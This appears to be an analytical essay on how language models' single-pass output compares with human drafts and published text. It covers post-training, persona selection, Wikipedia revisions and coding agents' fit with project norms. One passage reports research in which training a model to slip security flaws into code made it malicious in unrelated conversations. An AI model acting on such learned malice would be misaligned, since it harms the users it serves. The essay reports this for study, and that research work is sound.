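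Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised versions of this problem with his comparison. One argued that the difficulty of the two tasks can't be compared without saying how well someone must do each. Brains also constantly predict sensory input, and doing that perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Getting by as a typical human is easier than predicting text almost perfectly, but this compares ordinary performance at one task with near-perfect performance at another.

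Another commenter imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. To play perfectly, the player would have to break the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has not learned to do that.

The same point applies to the minimum of a loss, the score that training is meant to reduce. The minimum describes a perfect predictor, and a trained model with limited computation may be nowhere near it. The model may also make its predictions in ways that can't be inferred from the minimum. For instance, one commenter suggested that imitating the process behind a person's systematic mistakes is often the way to predict them that takes the least computation. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* draws a parallel with theories that the brain also learns by predicting its next sensory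 input. Knowing that prediction shaped such a system is not enough to know how the finished system works.

Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the idea that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. His argument does rebut that idea, because training keeps rewarding better predictions beyond human level. It does not show that a given model can write in one pass what people wrote in ten drafts. The implied author likewise describes the target of training, and a real model may copy that author's habit of never revising long before it matches the author's accuracy.

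### What post-training changes

A later reviewer of Yudkowsky's post said the question had become academic by 2024, because developers no longer trained models only to predict human text. Assistants also go through post-training, and researchers disagree about how much of the original predictor remains afterward.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a base model learns to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The paper credits janus and Andreas, among others, with the underlying idea. One version of the account treats each training example as evidence about who is writing. For example, training a model to slip security flaws into code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who inserts such flaws unprompted is more likely to be malicious. If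 the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the same answer is no longer evidence of malice, and the broader change does not occur.

If this were the whole effect, post-training would change which authors the model imitates but not the kind of text it imitates. A model that imitates careful authors should make fewer errors, but it would not necessarily learn to check its work, because careful authors do most of their checking before anyone else reads the text.

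Marks and colleagues suspect that this strict version is too strong, though their own evidence is mixed. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without using the usual dialogue format, it continued the text as part of a computer file, much as a base model might. In another test, a user describes a pleasant task and a harmful one, and says that a coin flip will decide between them. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, continuing the user's text, assigned a probability of 88 percent to the result that led to the pleasant task and 1 percent to the other. Its base model typically assigned about 50 percent to each. So post-training had changed the model's predictions even where it was not writing as the Assistant.

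*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) identifies directions in Olmo 3's internal activity that correspond to four character traits. The directions were present after 0.22 percent of the base model's training, and most of them could still steer the behaviour of the finished assistant. Post-training changed how strongly the traits showed but did not erase them, and it suppressed them mainly in the stage that uses pairs of better and worse answers. This supports the idea of selection, at least for those four traits.

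But post-training also moves models away from human behaviour. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability models gave to the participants' actual responses, including the mistaken ones. Assistants and reasoning models nearly always did worse than the base models they came from. The differences were small on average, at 0.11 standard deviations for assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. But they have grown in newer models, from 0.02 in Alibaba's Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while base models have become better at predicting people. Most of these experiments did not involve drafting a document, so they show only that post-trained models predict people in general less accurately than base models do.

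Post-training changes writing in a similar way. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares how people, base models and post-trained models continue the same prefixes. It finds that post-training moves the output away from ordinary human text and toward a narrower assistant style.

Rewarding correct answers changes more than which author a model imitates. A program that checks only the final answer does not compare each token with a published solution, so a model can make a mistake, fix it and still earn the reward. Xiang and colleagues report that most models' solutions to competition problems were about as long as published human solutions. OpenAI's o1 models, early reasoning models, were the exception. They also solved far more of the problems, and in most cases their lead grew as the problems became harder. Xiang and colleagues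 take this as evidence that o1 writes out the kind of search that published solutions omit.

A model with a reasoning trace can therefore work more like a human author than like the implied author, because it can make an error in the trace and leave it out of the answer. If the weaker model in the illustration caught 90 percent of its 500 errors in the trace, 50 of its 10,000 claims would be wrong, half as many as in the human authors' finished texts.

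## Wikipedia articles and codebases as text with many authors

A Wikipedia article or a file of source code may have dozens of contributors who worked years apart and knew different things, whereas someone who writes an essay alone usually believes the same things in the last paragraph as in the first. The finished text does not mark where the contributor changes, so a model that predicts it has to allow for a change at almost any point.

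### One paragraph and one source file

Here is an invented paragraph of the kind found in many Wikipedia articles about towns:

> Ashbeck Mill, built in 1874, employed about 400 people until it closed in 2012. A developer converted it into flats in 2016. Its noon whistle is audible across the valley.

Suppose one editor wrote the first and last sentences in 2008, when the text read "employs about 400 people". A second editor changed the verb in 2012 and added that the mill had closed. A third inserted the sentence about the flats in 2016, but no one updated the mention of the whistle.

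Some of this wording follows Wikipedia's rules. Editors are supposed to write neutrally, so they don't call the mill magnificent, and they normally use British spelling for British subjects. Other wording follows earlier decisions. If editors once agreed on the talk page to call the building Ashbeck Mill and not Ashbeck Works, later editors keep the name, though the article doesn't explain why. The whistle sentence comes after a seam, a place where one contributor's assumptions meet another's. Its author assumed the mill was still working, but the editors who wrote the preceding text knew it had closed.

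Seams change what a model should predict, because each history in the sum over production histories now also includes who wrote which sentence. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the next sentence has a 70 percent chance of coming from an editor who knows about the mill's closure and a 30 percent chance of coming from one who doesn't. Informed editors imply that the mill is running in 1 sentence out of 1,000, and uninformed editors in 1 out of 10. The next sentence then has a 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 3 percent, chance of implying that the mill is running. That is roughly 30 times the figure for a single informed author. An ideal predictor would assign this probability, so it would sometimes contradict itself when generating an article, as two editors who never spoke might contradict each other.

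Each article in the artificial encyclopedia that Andreas used had one author. When an article has several authors, an error is weaker evidence that the text after it will build on that error, because the next sentence may come from someone who knows better.

Codebases also combine edits made at different times. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* A developer wanted parse_crontab, a Python project that reads crontab entries, which tell a computer when to run a task, to work under both Python 2 and Python 3. Python 3 lacks Python 2's `xrange` function, so the developer added a few lines near the top of a file that make `xrange` another name for Python 3's `range`. The lines also define which types of number the code accepts. Later commits added functions that rely on both definitions.

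In one of those functions, `xrange` looks like a mistake to anyone who knows only Python 3. To predict it, a model has to connect it with an earlier decision in a distant part of the file. Anyone who changes the lines at the top may break functions they have never read.

### Whom a model might imitate

A model that predicts a text with many authors could be imitating any of several people or standards. The table gives three possibilities and what each would predict.

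| Target of imitation | The mill paragraph | The crontab file |
|---|---|---|
| The last editor | Everything fits what people knew in 2016, so the whistle is in the past tense or gone | Code in the style of the latest commit throughout |
| An average contributor | Typical spelling, vocabulary and sentence length, with few unusual choices | The most common wording in Python generally, such as `range` |
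| The shared norms | A neutral tone, British spelling and a source for each claim | The names defined at the top of the file, with tests for each change |

An ideal predictor would reproduce the whole mixture of these, including the outdated whistle and the occasional editor who ignores the rules, rather than match any one of them exactly.

The last editor is the easiest target to test, because Wikipedia dates every version. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and looked for the month whose versions each model gave the highest probability. RedPajama's training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model gave the highest probability to versions from mid-2019.

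Newer base models show an even larger gap. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) used the same method in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* and found that the best fit was May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and September 2018 for OLMo 2 7B, though both models have training data up to December 2023.

Cheng and colleagues trace the gap to web crawls, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles, including copies on other sites. Programs that remove duplicates often miss these copies. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data were versions from before 2023. Training sets therefore contain more of Wikipedia's history than their builders intended, but the versions appear as separate documents, with no indication that one replaced another.

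This is evidence that the last editor is not the target. It has little to do with the number of authors, though, because old copies would have the same effect if one person had kept each article up to date.

### Completing Wikipedia articles from their openings

The other two targets are easier to examine in text that models write. In *Domain Regeneration*, Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) gave models the first 256 words of millions of English Wikipedia articles and had them write the full articles. They compared the results with the originals on reading level and four measures of sentence structure. Two count the different grammatical relations and types of phrase in a sentence. A third measures how deeply phrases are nested. The fourth, the Yngve score, is high for sentences that branch to the left, such as one with a long clause as its subject.

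Reading level here means the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which estimates the American school grade a text suits from the length of its sentences and words. The originals averaged grade 10.8 and the versions by Llama 2 70B averaged 12.4, a rise of about 0.6 of the originals' standard deviation. The standard deviation fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and unusually difficult articles became rarer. All four measures of sentence structure also varied less, and sentences with very high Yngve scores or very many types of phrase became less common.

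The average rose, whereas imitating an average contributor would have reduced variety and left the average unchanged. Ju and colleagues also tested the models on Explain Like I'm Five, a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and found that the models' answers were easier to read than the originals. They conclude that models overshoot, making complex kinds of text more complex and simple kinds simpler. This looks more like exaggerating a genre's norms than imitating an average contributor.

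But the models also broke some of Wikipedia's norms. Llama 2 added value judgments, sometimes replaced British spellings with American ones, and often ended with a summary. It closed an article on the letter A by describing A as "an important and versatile letter".

Several features of the experiment could explain these results without any reference to many authors:

- **Post-training.** All the models had been through it, which may be enough to narrow their style.
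- **The prompt.** It requested a "well-structured" article of at least 700 words, but the originals averaged 442. Reading-level scores also vary less by chance in longer articles, which could account for some of the lost variety. The measures of sentence structure avoid this problem because Ju and colleagues calculated them for each sentence.
- **Other kinds of text.** On most measures, variety also fell in the forum answers, which usually have one author each.

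The loss of variety is therefore well established for these models, but it is probably not specific to text that many people wrote.

### When editors change a passage

Wikipedia editors keep changing articles after a model's training ends. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, tested whether these changes affect how well models can read the articles. For the Wikipedia passages in six collections of questions, they searched the articles' revision histories for edited versions that still contained the answers. For eight models with public training data, they measured how similar in meaning each edited passage was to the article of the same title in that data.

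Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, OLMo 2 7B answered 71.1 percent correctly when similarity was between 0.9 and 1, and 12.5 percent when it was between 0.1 and 0.2. The score could fall below the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing because Wu and colleagues had removed every question that a model could answer correctly without the passage. A model that ignored the passage and repeated its earlier answer would therefore score close to zero. The result suggests that the model made much less use of unfamiliar passages.

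The size of the effect depended on the task. On SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is usually a phrase in the passage, accuracy across the models fell by about 8 percentage points for every 0.1 drop in similarity. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several passages, it fell by about 2 points. People who answered a sample of the same questions did not do consistently worse on the less familiar passages, so the edits had probably not made the questions harder. Base models showed the same general decline, so post-training can't be the whole cause.

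These models had at most 13 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. The study also compares different passages, which may differ in more than their similarity to the training data. Even if this similarity explains the whole drop, a single author's revisions could have the same effect, so Wikipedia's many editors matter here mainly because they keep changing the text.

### Correct code that maintainers reject

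Maintainers of software projects decide which changes to accept, and they consider more than whether the code works. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI agents and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. They approved only 68 percent of the human changes. After adjusting for the maintainers' strictness, the researchers found that they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed automatic tests.

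Some of those changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, which the tests had missed. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. People normally revise their work after feedback, but the agents could not. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Outside such experiments, maintainers may also reject code because an AI wrote it. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) finds that maintainers left no comment when they closed most of the pull requests they had marked as AI slop. In some other cases, their only stated reason was that the code looked AI-generated. Rejections in live projects are therefore a poor measure of how well the code fits.

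Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Commit*, call code "alien" when it works but seems to come from someone who has never read the project. An agent may write a new helper function when the project already has one, or ignore unwritten boundaries between parts of the program. The researchers argue that the current code is not enough to prevent this, because it does not show why earlier contributors built it that way.

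In *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents with three lightweight models on 121 tasks from six Python projects to measure how well they follow a project's norms. The agents met 88 to 96 percent of the norms about how the program should behave, but only 25 to 34 percent of those about the contribution itself, such as adding tests, updating documentation and matching the project's style.

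In one task, an agent extended a function in Jinja, a library for filling in text templates. Its change passed all 171 tests, but the agent did not add the entry to the list of changes that the project's guide for contributors requires. In another task, an agent added a new way to process text in chunks to Tiktoken, a library that converts text into tokens. The existing code first repairs certain malformed characters, and a comment explains why. The agent's code skipped this repair and still passed all 18 tests.

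Both requirements were in the project's own files. When He and colleagues collected such norms into a guide and gave it to the agents, compliance with the contribution norms rose to between 33 and 49 percent. General documentation of the code made little difference. Missing context therefore explains part of the problem, but even with the guide, the agents failed to meet more than half of these norms.

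Li and colleagues tried to teach an agent from a project's history instead. The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, attempted a past change without seeing how the developers had made it. It then compared its attempt with theirs and wrote down what it had learned. After up to 24 such exercises, it received these notes as part of its input for seven later tasks from the same project. Its underlying model received no further training.

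Li and colleagues arranged the exercises in four ways. In the most successful arrangement, the files the agent changed overlapped 80 percent with those the developers had changed, compared with 61 percent for an agent without notes. Its changes were 69 percent longer than the developers', compared with 159 percent without notes. In another arrangement, the notes did not improve the overlap.

The 19-point gain probably overstates the benefit. The agent without notes should have performed about equally well in all four comparisons, but its overlap ranged from 61 to 72 percent. Across the four comparisons, the notes raised average overlap from 68 to 78 percent. Even that average gain is uncertain because it comes from only seven tasks in one project.

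The notes also did not bring the code's style closer to the project's. In the one setup that Li and colleagues break down, two AI judges preferred the style of the agent with notes in 27 percent of comparisons and the style of the agent without notes in 38 percent. The history seems to have helped the agent find where to make a change and avoid redundant code.

None of these experiments varied the number of contributors. A programmer working alone also has habits and old decisions that a newcomer wouldn't know about. More contributors probably add more conventions, but the evidence so far is about missing project knowledge.

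### Building on developers' code or on an agent's own

In October 2026, Pan and colleagues published a test of whether code that agents write is harder to build on than code that developers write. The test used 100 sequences of three tasks from 50 Python projects. An agent did the second and third tasks twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own, with the same model and hidden tests each time. Five coding systems, each with two models, produced 1,996 pairs of runs.

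The table gives the agents' success rate when they built on their own changes minus their success rate when they built on the developers' changes, in percentage points. Brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Tasks compared | Pairs | New task solved | New task solved and all earlier tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| All second and third tasks | 1,996 | −5.6 (−7.2 to −4.1) | −14.0 (−16.1 to −11.9) |
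| Agent's earlier code fails earlier tests | 1,349 | −7.6 (−9.7 to −5.6) | −21.9 (−24.5 to −19.3) |
| Agent's earlier code passes them | 647 | −1.4 (−4.0 to +1.1) | +2.3 (−0.9 to +5.5) |
| Same, without tasks already solved or impossible to check | 619 | −1.1 (−3.8 to +1.6) | +2.7 (−0.5 to +6.1) |

On the first task, where both runs started from identical code, the difference was +1.8 points (0.0 to +3.7), so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain the later losses.

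In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's earlier code failed some earlier tests. Part of the 21.9-point gap is automatic, because an old failure counts against the agent unless the agent fixes it. Agents seldom did, and only 1.9 percent of these runs ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7 percent when the same tasks started from the developers' code. But the agents also solved the new task less often, so the old failures made new work harder too.

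When the agent's earlier code passed the tests, it was about as good a starting point as the developers' code. The last row rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point on the stricter measure, but a disadvantage of up to 3.8 points remains possible for the new task alone. Pan and colleagues also checked six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including length and complexity, and none reliably predicted when a change would hinder the next task.

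The crontab file was one exception. An agent that had to make the code work under Python 3 fixed only the function that the task used and did not add the definitions at the top. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the missing definitions, and 8 of 10 tests failed during an unrelated task about ranges of weekdays. The tests for the first task could not detect the problem because the code that needed those definitions did not exist yet.

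The agents' code may have looked somewhat worse than it was because many of the tests came from the developers. A working function can fail such a test if the agent gave it a different name, and 26 percent of the inherited failures involved missing or mismatched names and function signatures. But agents still solved 4.4 points fewer new tasks (−7.7 to −1.0) where the earlier code ran but gave wrong results.

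The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of having many authors, because Pan and colleagues did not study code that several agents, or agents and people, had written together. Each agent built only on its own changes, although it began every task in a new session and could learn about its earlier work only from the code. The main problem was failed tests, which would also cause trouble in a project with one programmer. To isolate the effect of having many authors, researchers would need to compare projects of similar age and size written by different numbers of people.

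## Whether model output resembles a first draft or a published version

A language model generates text in a single pass, as someone might type a first draft, but it learns mostly from finished text. Its output could therefore resemble a first draft, a finished text, or neither. To find out, researchers need early and later versions of the same text, both written by the same person. The table lists four possible tests.

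| Test | Result that would suggest finished text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the probabilities a base model gives to a draft and to its final version | The final version is more probable | It covers people's texts, not the model's own |
| Train a classifier on drafts and final versions, then apply it to model output | The classifier labels the output "final" | The output may differ from both, but the classifier has to choose |
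| Have editors work on model text and human drafts without knowing which is which | Editors change the model text less, or in other ways | Editors also change published text |
| Compare the grammar and rhetoric of model output with published prose | Each feature is about as common in both | Without drafts in the comparison, a difference has no direction |

Several collections contain suitable pairs. *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022) has essays about self-driving cars by 86 university students. In 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, each student wrote a draft and revised it after receiving an expert's comments. *IteraTeR*, by Du and colleagues, has successive versions of arXiv abstracts, Wikipedia articles and news stories. *CASIMIR* reserves 3,733 pairs of versions, from 1,597 scientific articles, for testing. But authors do most of their work before they post a first version, so the earlier text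 in a public pair is seldom a rough draft. News stories may also change because something new has happened rather than because the writing needed work.

### The probability of drafts and final versions

A base model can give a probability to any text, including a draft that it would be unlikely to write. Longer texts generally have lower probabilities, so researchers often compare perplexity, which adjusts for the number of tokens, n:

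perplexity = p(x)^(−1/n)

A text with lower perplexity is easier for a model to predict. If a model gives the four-token sentence "The results were mixed" a probability of 0.00003, for example, the sentence's perplexity is about 13.5. That is the same perplexity as if the model had chosen each token at random from 13.5 equally likely ones.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether a modern base model's output is closer to real first drafts or to their published versions. Ito, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2019) came closest in *Diamonds in the Rough*. They took sentences from published computational linguistics papers, machine-translated them into Japanese, and paid Japanese crowdworkers to translate them back into English. The workers had 15 minutes for three sentences and could leave a gap where they couldn't think of the right expression. In a sample of 500 pairs, these stand-ins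 for drafts had an average perplexity of 1,373, compared with 147 for the published sentences.

The gap is large, but it is weak evidence about today's models. Ito and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from only the four before it. They trained it on papers from the same field, so it would almost certainly favour that field's usual wording. The crowdworkers were also translating someone else's finished thought into a second language, so their sentences have the rough wording of a draft even though they didn't have to decide what to say.

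Repeating the test with a modern model could give misleading results. The final versions might be in its training data and the drafts not, so the final versions could get lower perplexity because the model had memorised them. Predictable wording also lowers perplexity, whether or not the writing is good. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) reports the perplexity of several short continuations under OLMo 2 13B. A continuation that repeated itself and one in very simple language had the lowest values. The highest was for a well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" to describe a sound.

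Good editing can therefore make text score as more or less predictable. Deleting "it is important to note that" from a sentence usually makes the sentence more probable because it is shorter, but may raise its perplexity because the deleted words were easy to predict and the remaining ones are harder on average.

Both measures also treat the draft and the final version as unrelated documents. *Learning to Model Editing Processes* (2022) proposes a model that assigns each version a probability given the earlier ones. Such a model would help to study how people revise, but an ordinary base model doesn't provide this probability.

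### Training a classifier on drafts

A classifier could learn from examples what distinguishes drafts from final versions, without assuming that predictable wording is better. Afrin (2019), in *Annotation and Classification of Sentence-level Revision Improvement*, trained a similar classifier on student essays to predict whether annotators judged a revised sentence better than the original. It did better than simple baselines despite having few examples to learn from, but Afrin did not apply it to text by language models.

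Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained models to judge writing quality using paragraphs written by a language model and the same paragraphs after professional editing. The best one matched 74 percent of 4,729 human judgments, some of which compared a person's text with a model's. General-purpose models such as GPT-4o scored close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Because all the unedited paragraphs in the training pairs came from a language model, the trained models learned to recognise unedited model text, and their scores can't show whether that text resembles a human draft.

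No study appears to have trained a classifier on human drafts and final versions and then used it to place model output between them. If such a classifier learned to identify drafts by their typing errors, it would label almost everything a model writes as final, even text that resembled a draft in other ways. Researchers could correct the spelling in both versions before training, and could allow a third answer for text unlike either.

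### What editors change

The paragraphs in those training pairs come from LAMP, a collection that Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu had made earlier for *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2025). They started with published paragraphs, mostly fiction from *The New Yorker*, and had GPT-4o turn each one into a writing instruction. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B then wrote 1,057 new paragraphs from these instructions, and were also told to avoid clichés and ornamental language. Eighteen writers with training in creative writing edited the results, making 8,035 changes, or about eight per paragraph.

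The writers assigned each change to one of seven categories. Chakrabarty and colleagues had derived the categories from about 50 labels that eight writers came up with in a pilot study.

| Fault | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Awkward word choice and phrasing | 28% |
| Poor sentence structure | 20% |
| Unnecessary or redundant exposition | 18% |
| Cliché | 17% |
| Purple prose, lack of specific detail, and inconsistent tense, taken together | About 17% |

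The mix was similar for all three models. Most edits replaced one wording with another, while 18 percent were mainly deletions and 8 percent mainly insertions. Some replacements added to the story as well as improving the style. One model wrote of "a brief reprieve from the unsaid words that floated between them". The editor rewrote this to say that the woman had time to think of what to say, and added that she had not told the others her boyfriend was black. The editor had to decide what the secret was, because the model's phrase only hinted at one.

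These edits show what professional writers dislike in model paragraphs, but not whether the paragraphs resemble drafts, because the writers did not edit any human drafts for comparison. Several said that model text needed far more changes than people's writing, but they were relying on memory. The categories are also imprecise. When three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs, their agreement about which passages to change averaged 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell to 0.23 when agreement also required the same reason for the change.

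The missing comparison matters because editors find things to change in published text too. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write new abstracts for 45 computer science papers, using passages extracted from each paper. They recruited 300 people with a background in the field to edit either these abstracts or the published ones, and excluded three people from the analysis because their responses were malformed. Each person edited three abstracts and could earn a bonus if reviewers accepted the result.

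When the editors did not know who had written an abstract, they changed an average of 310 characters in the published abstracts and 245 in GPT-4o's. They also rated GPT-4o's as more readable, at 73 out of 100 compared with 68. The amount of editing is a poor measure of how close a text is to a draft, because it would class the published abstracts as the drafts, and because people who are paid to edit will probably edit whatever they receive.

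Editors with doctorates did the opposite and changed GPT-4o's abstracts more. They may have noticed faults that less experienced writers took for fluency. However, when reviewers compared every edited abstract with the published original, a majority preferred the edited one in 71 to 77 percent of cases, whether the starting text came from a person or GPT-4o.

Editors also change text differently depending on who they believe wrote it. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* analyses 869 keystroke logs from the same experiment, divided into bursts of editing. Among people with at least a master's degree, learning that an abstract came from an AI lowered the share of bursts that restructured text by 16 percentage points and raised the share that only substituted words by 19 points. Learning that a person had written it had the opposite effect. The writers in the LAMP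 pilot knew they were editing model text, which may have influenced the faults they named.

### Grammar and rhetoric compared with published text

Counting grammatical features avoids relying on editors' opinions. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2024) collected research articles, news, fiction, blogs, scripts and podcast transcripts. Their two collections had 8,290 and 9,615 usable texts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text and had them write the next 500. They then compared each continuation with the original author's on 66 features, including passives, hedges and nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development".

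The four models with post-training used present participial clauses 2 to 5 times as often as people did. An example is GPT-4o's "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". The four models also used nominalizations 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as people did. It used words like "camaraderie" and "tapestry" more than 100 times as often.

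The two base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates, and the 70-billion-parameter models were no more humanlike than the 8-billion ones. A classifier that simply added up the evidence from each feature could tell the base models' text from human text about 75 percent of the time and the post-trained models' text more than 90 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The base models' text also had faults, such as a document by the smaller Llama that repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times.

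These results place base models nearer than assistants to published text. Reinhart and colleagues did not include drafts, so we can't tell from their results whether assistants differ from published text by being more like drafts. There is a small hint in the passive voice, which appeared in 34.0 percent of the draft sentences and 29.6 percent of the published ones in the pairs by Ito and colleagues. If revision tends to remove passives, GPT-4o has gone further in that direction than published text, much as Llama 2 exaggerated the difficulty of Wikipedia articles. But this is only one feature, and the drafts in those pairs were translations.

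### People's revisions and models' revisions of the same essays

If model text is simply more finished than a student's draft, students' revisions should bring their drafts closer to it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, gave GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku the 86 first drafts from ArgRewrite, along with the expert's comments, and compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

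When the students revised their essays, the frequency of each part of speech typically changed by less than 5 percent. When the models were given a general instruction to improve the essay, they used 57 to 90 percent more adjectives and 40 to 60 percent fewer pronouns. Even when told to make minimal edits, they removed 31 to 56 percent of the pronouns. *Beemo* (2024) also reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B edited more heavily than their prompts specified.

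To compare the meaning of the essays, Abdulhai and colleagues used a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. They then plotted the lists in two dimensions. When students revised their essays, the essays' positions on the plot shifted short distances in many directions. When models revised the essays, the positions shifted further, nearly all in the same direction, into an area that contained none of the students' own drafts or revisions.

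On these measures, the models' essays resemble neither the students' first drafts nor their second drafts, so the models did not just take the students' revisions further. This evidence is limited, because a two-dimensional plot discards most of the information and the students' second drafts were not ready for publication. The models were also rewriting someone else's essay, which may produce different text from writing a new one. In a separate experiment, however, people who relied heavily on GPT-4o mini to write an essay from scratch also produced texts that clustered apart from those people wrote alone.

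### Finished sentences with unexamined content

Model output might have the polished wording of a published version but the unchecked content of a first draft, because the finished text that models learn from contains the wording but not the checking behind it.

Some evidence supports the claim about the surface. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), people edited model text to sound like their own writing. An automatic classifier rated the language of the unedited model text most acceptable, the edited text 0.59 standard deviations lower, and the text that people had written themselves another 1.29 below that. Here too, people were writing for an experiment, so the result shows that models write more correctly than people do in such conditions, but perhaps not more correctly than published authors.

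The keystroke study compares GPT-4o's abstracts with published ones, using a program to score writing quality. GPT-4o's abstracts scored higher on two sentence-level measures, by 0.45 standard deviations of the paired scores for agency (how clearly a sentence shows who does what) and 0.54 for structure (how directly the main parts of a sentence connect). The published abstracts scored 0.47 higher on coherence. These differences remained after people had edited both sets.

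Newer models had the same weakness when editing. Given a detailed description of good writing, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 significantly improved agency, structure and economy, but not coherence. Among abstracts that started in the top half for coherence, coherence fell by about 14 percentile points. Part of that drop may be statistical, because texts chosen for a high score tend to score closer to the average after anyone edits them.

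This looks like the predicted combination of polished writing and weaker content, but "coherence" here measures only whether new information comes late in a sentence and whether neighbouring sentences stay on the same topic. An abstract with a false conclusion could do well on both. GPT-4o also had little chance to produce unexamined content, because it worked from passages of peer-reviewed papers, and the researchers had checked those passages for accuracy.

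In LAMP, almost half of professional writers' edits to the models' fiction dealt with awkward wording or poor sentence structure, so the writers did not regard it as finished even at the level of the sentence. In paragraphs they rated more highly, they made fewer changes for awkward wording and cliché, but about as many for needless exposition and missing detail. The faults in the better paragraphs are therefore more often about what to include and what to leave out.

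Smooth wording can hide a failure to check the content, as in a revision of one ArgRewrite essay. The student had argued that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so America was perhaps not ready for them. Claude Haiku, told to correct only the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America is not ready. The new sentence is grammatical, but its reason now supports the opposite conclusion, which anyone rereading it for sense would probably notice.

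Abdulhai and colleagues chose that example to illustrate a problem, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. None of these studies properly tested the claim about content, which would require counting false statements and broken arguments in model output, in human first drafts and in the final versions of those drafts.

### Post-training, genre and hidden drafts

Most of the differences between model text and human text in these studies could come from post-training. The base models in the study by Reinhart and colleagues were also trained mainly on finished text and also generated text in a single pass, yet they showed much less of the assistants' style. In an earlier study, *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (2023), people wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early post-trained model, with the base model GPT-3, or alone. The essays written with InstructGPT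 were more alike than those in either other group, which also suggests that post-training has an effect.

Different companies' assistants now share much of this style. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories. All three shifted all 13 measures of style in the same direction, using longer words, more varied vocabulary and fewer first-person pronouns. This happened whether the prompt said "improve" or only "rewrite". A request to preserve the author's voice made the shifts 32 percent smaller but did not reverse them. The study did not include base models for comparison, so this polish could come from imitating published text or equally from post-training.

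A base model would give a cleaner test. Researchers could have it continue the first half of an ArgRewrite essay, then check whether the continuation is closer to the student's draft of the second half or to the revised version. They would have to try each version of the first half as the prefix, because mistakes in a prefix make further mistakes more likely.

The answer would still depend on what counts as a draft. Ito and colleagues compared several collections by counting the characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn an earlier sentence into the later one. For scientific papers before and after professional editing, the average was 4.8 characters, and only 39 percent of sentences changed. For their crowdworkers' sentences, the average was 47 characters, and 99 percent changed. The same model output could seem finished next to the crowdworkers' drafts and rough next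 to a manuscript ready for copy editing. Standards also vary by genre, so a repeated phrase may be a fault in a short story but help the reader in an abstract.

Finally, a model may have drafted its answer before giving it. Chakrabarty and colleagues made this drafting explicit by having a model mark the weak passages in its own paragraph and then rewrite them. Professional writers ranked the original paragraph, the model's rewrite and a version edited by another professional from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). The original averaged about 2.5, the model's rewrite 2.0 and the professional's version 1.5. The model could therefore make some of the improvements its single-pass text needed.

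A reasoning model could also write and revise a draft in its trace, though a trace doesn't guarantee better prose. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2024 evaluation of o1, in which people had no significant preference between its personal writing and that of GPT-4o, which has no separate trace. When a model does revise a draft in its trace, its answer is already a later version, so researchers who compare only the answer with a person's first draft are comparing texts from different stages of writing.

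## How one early error leads to further errors

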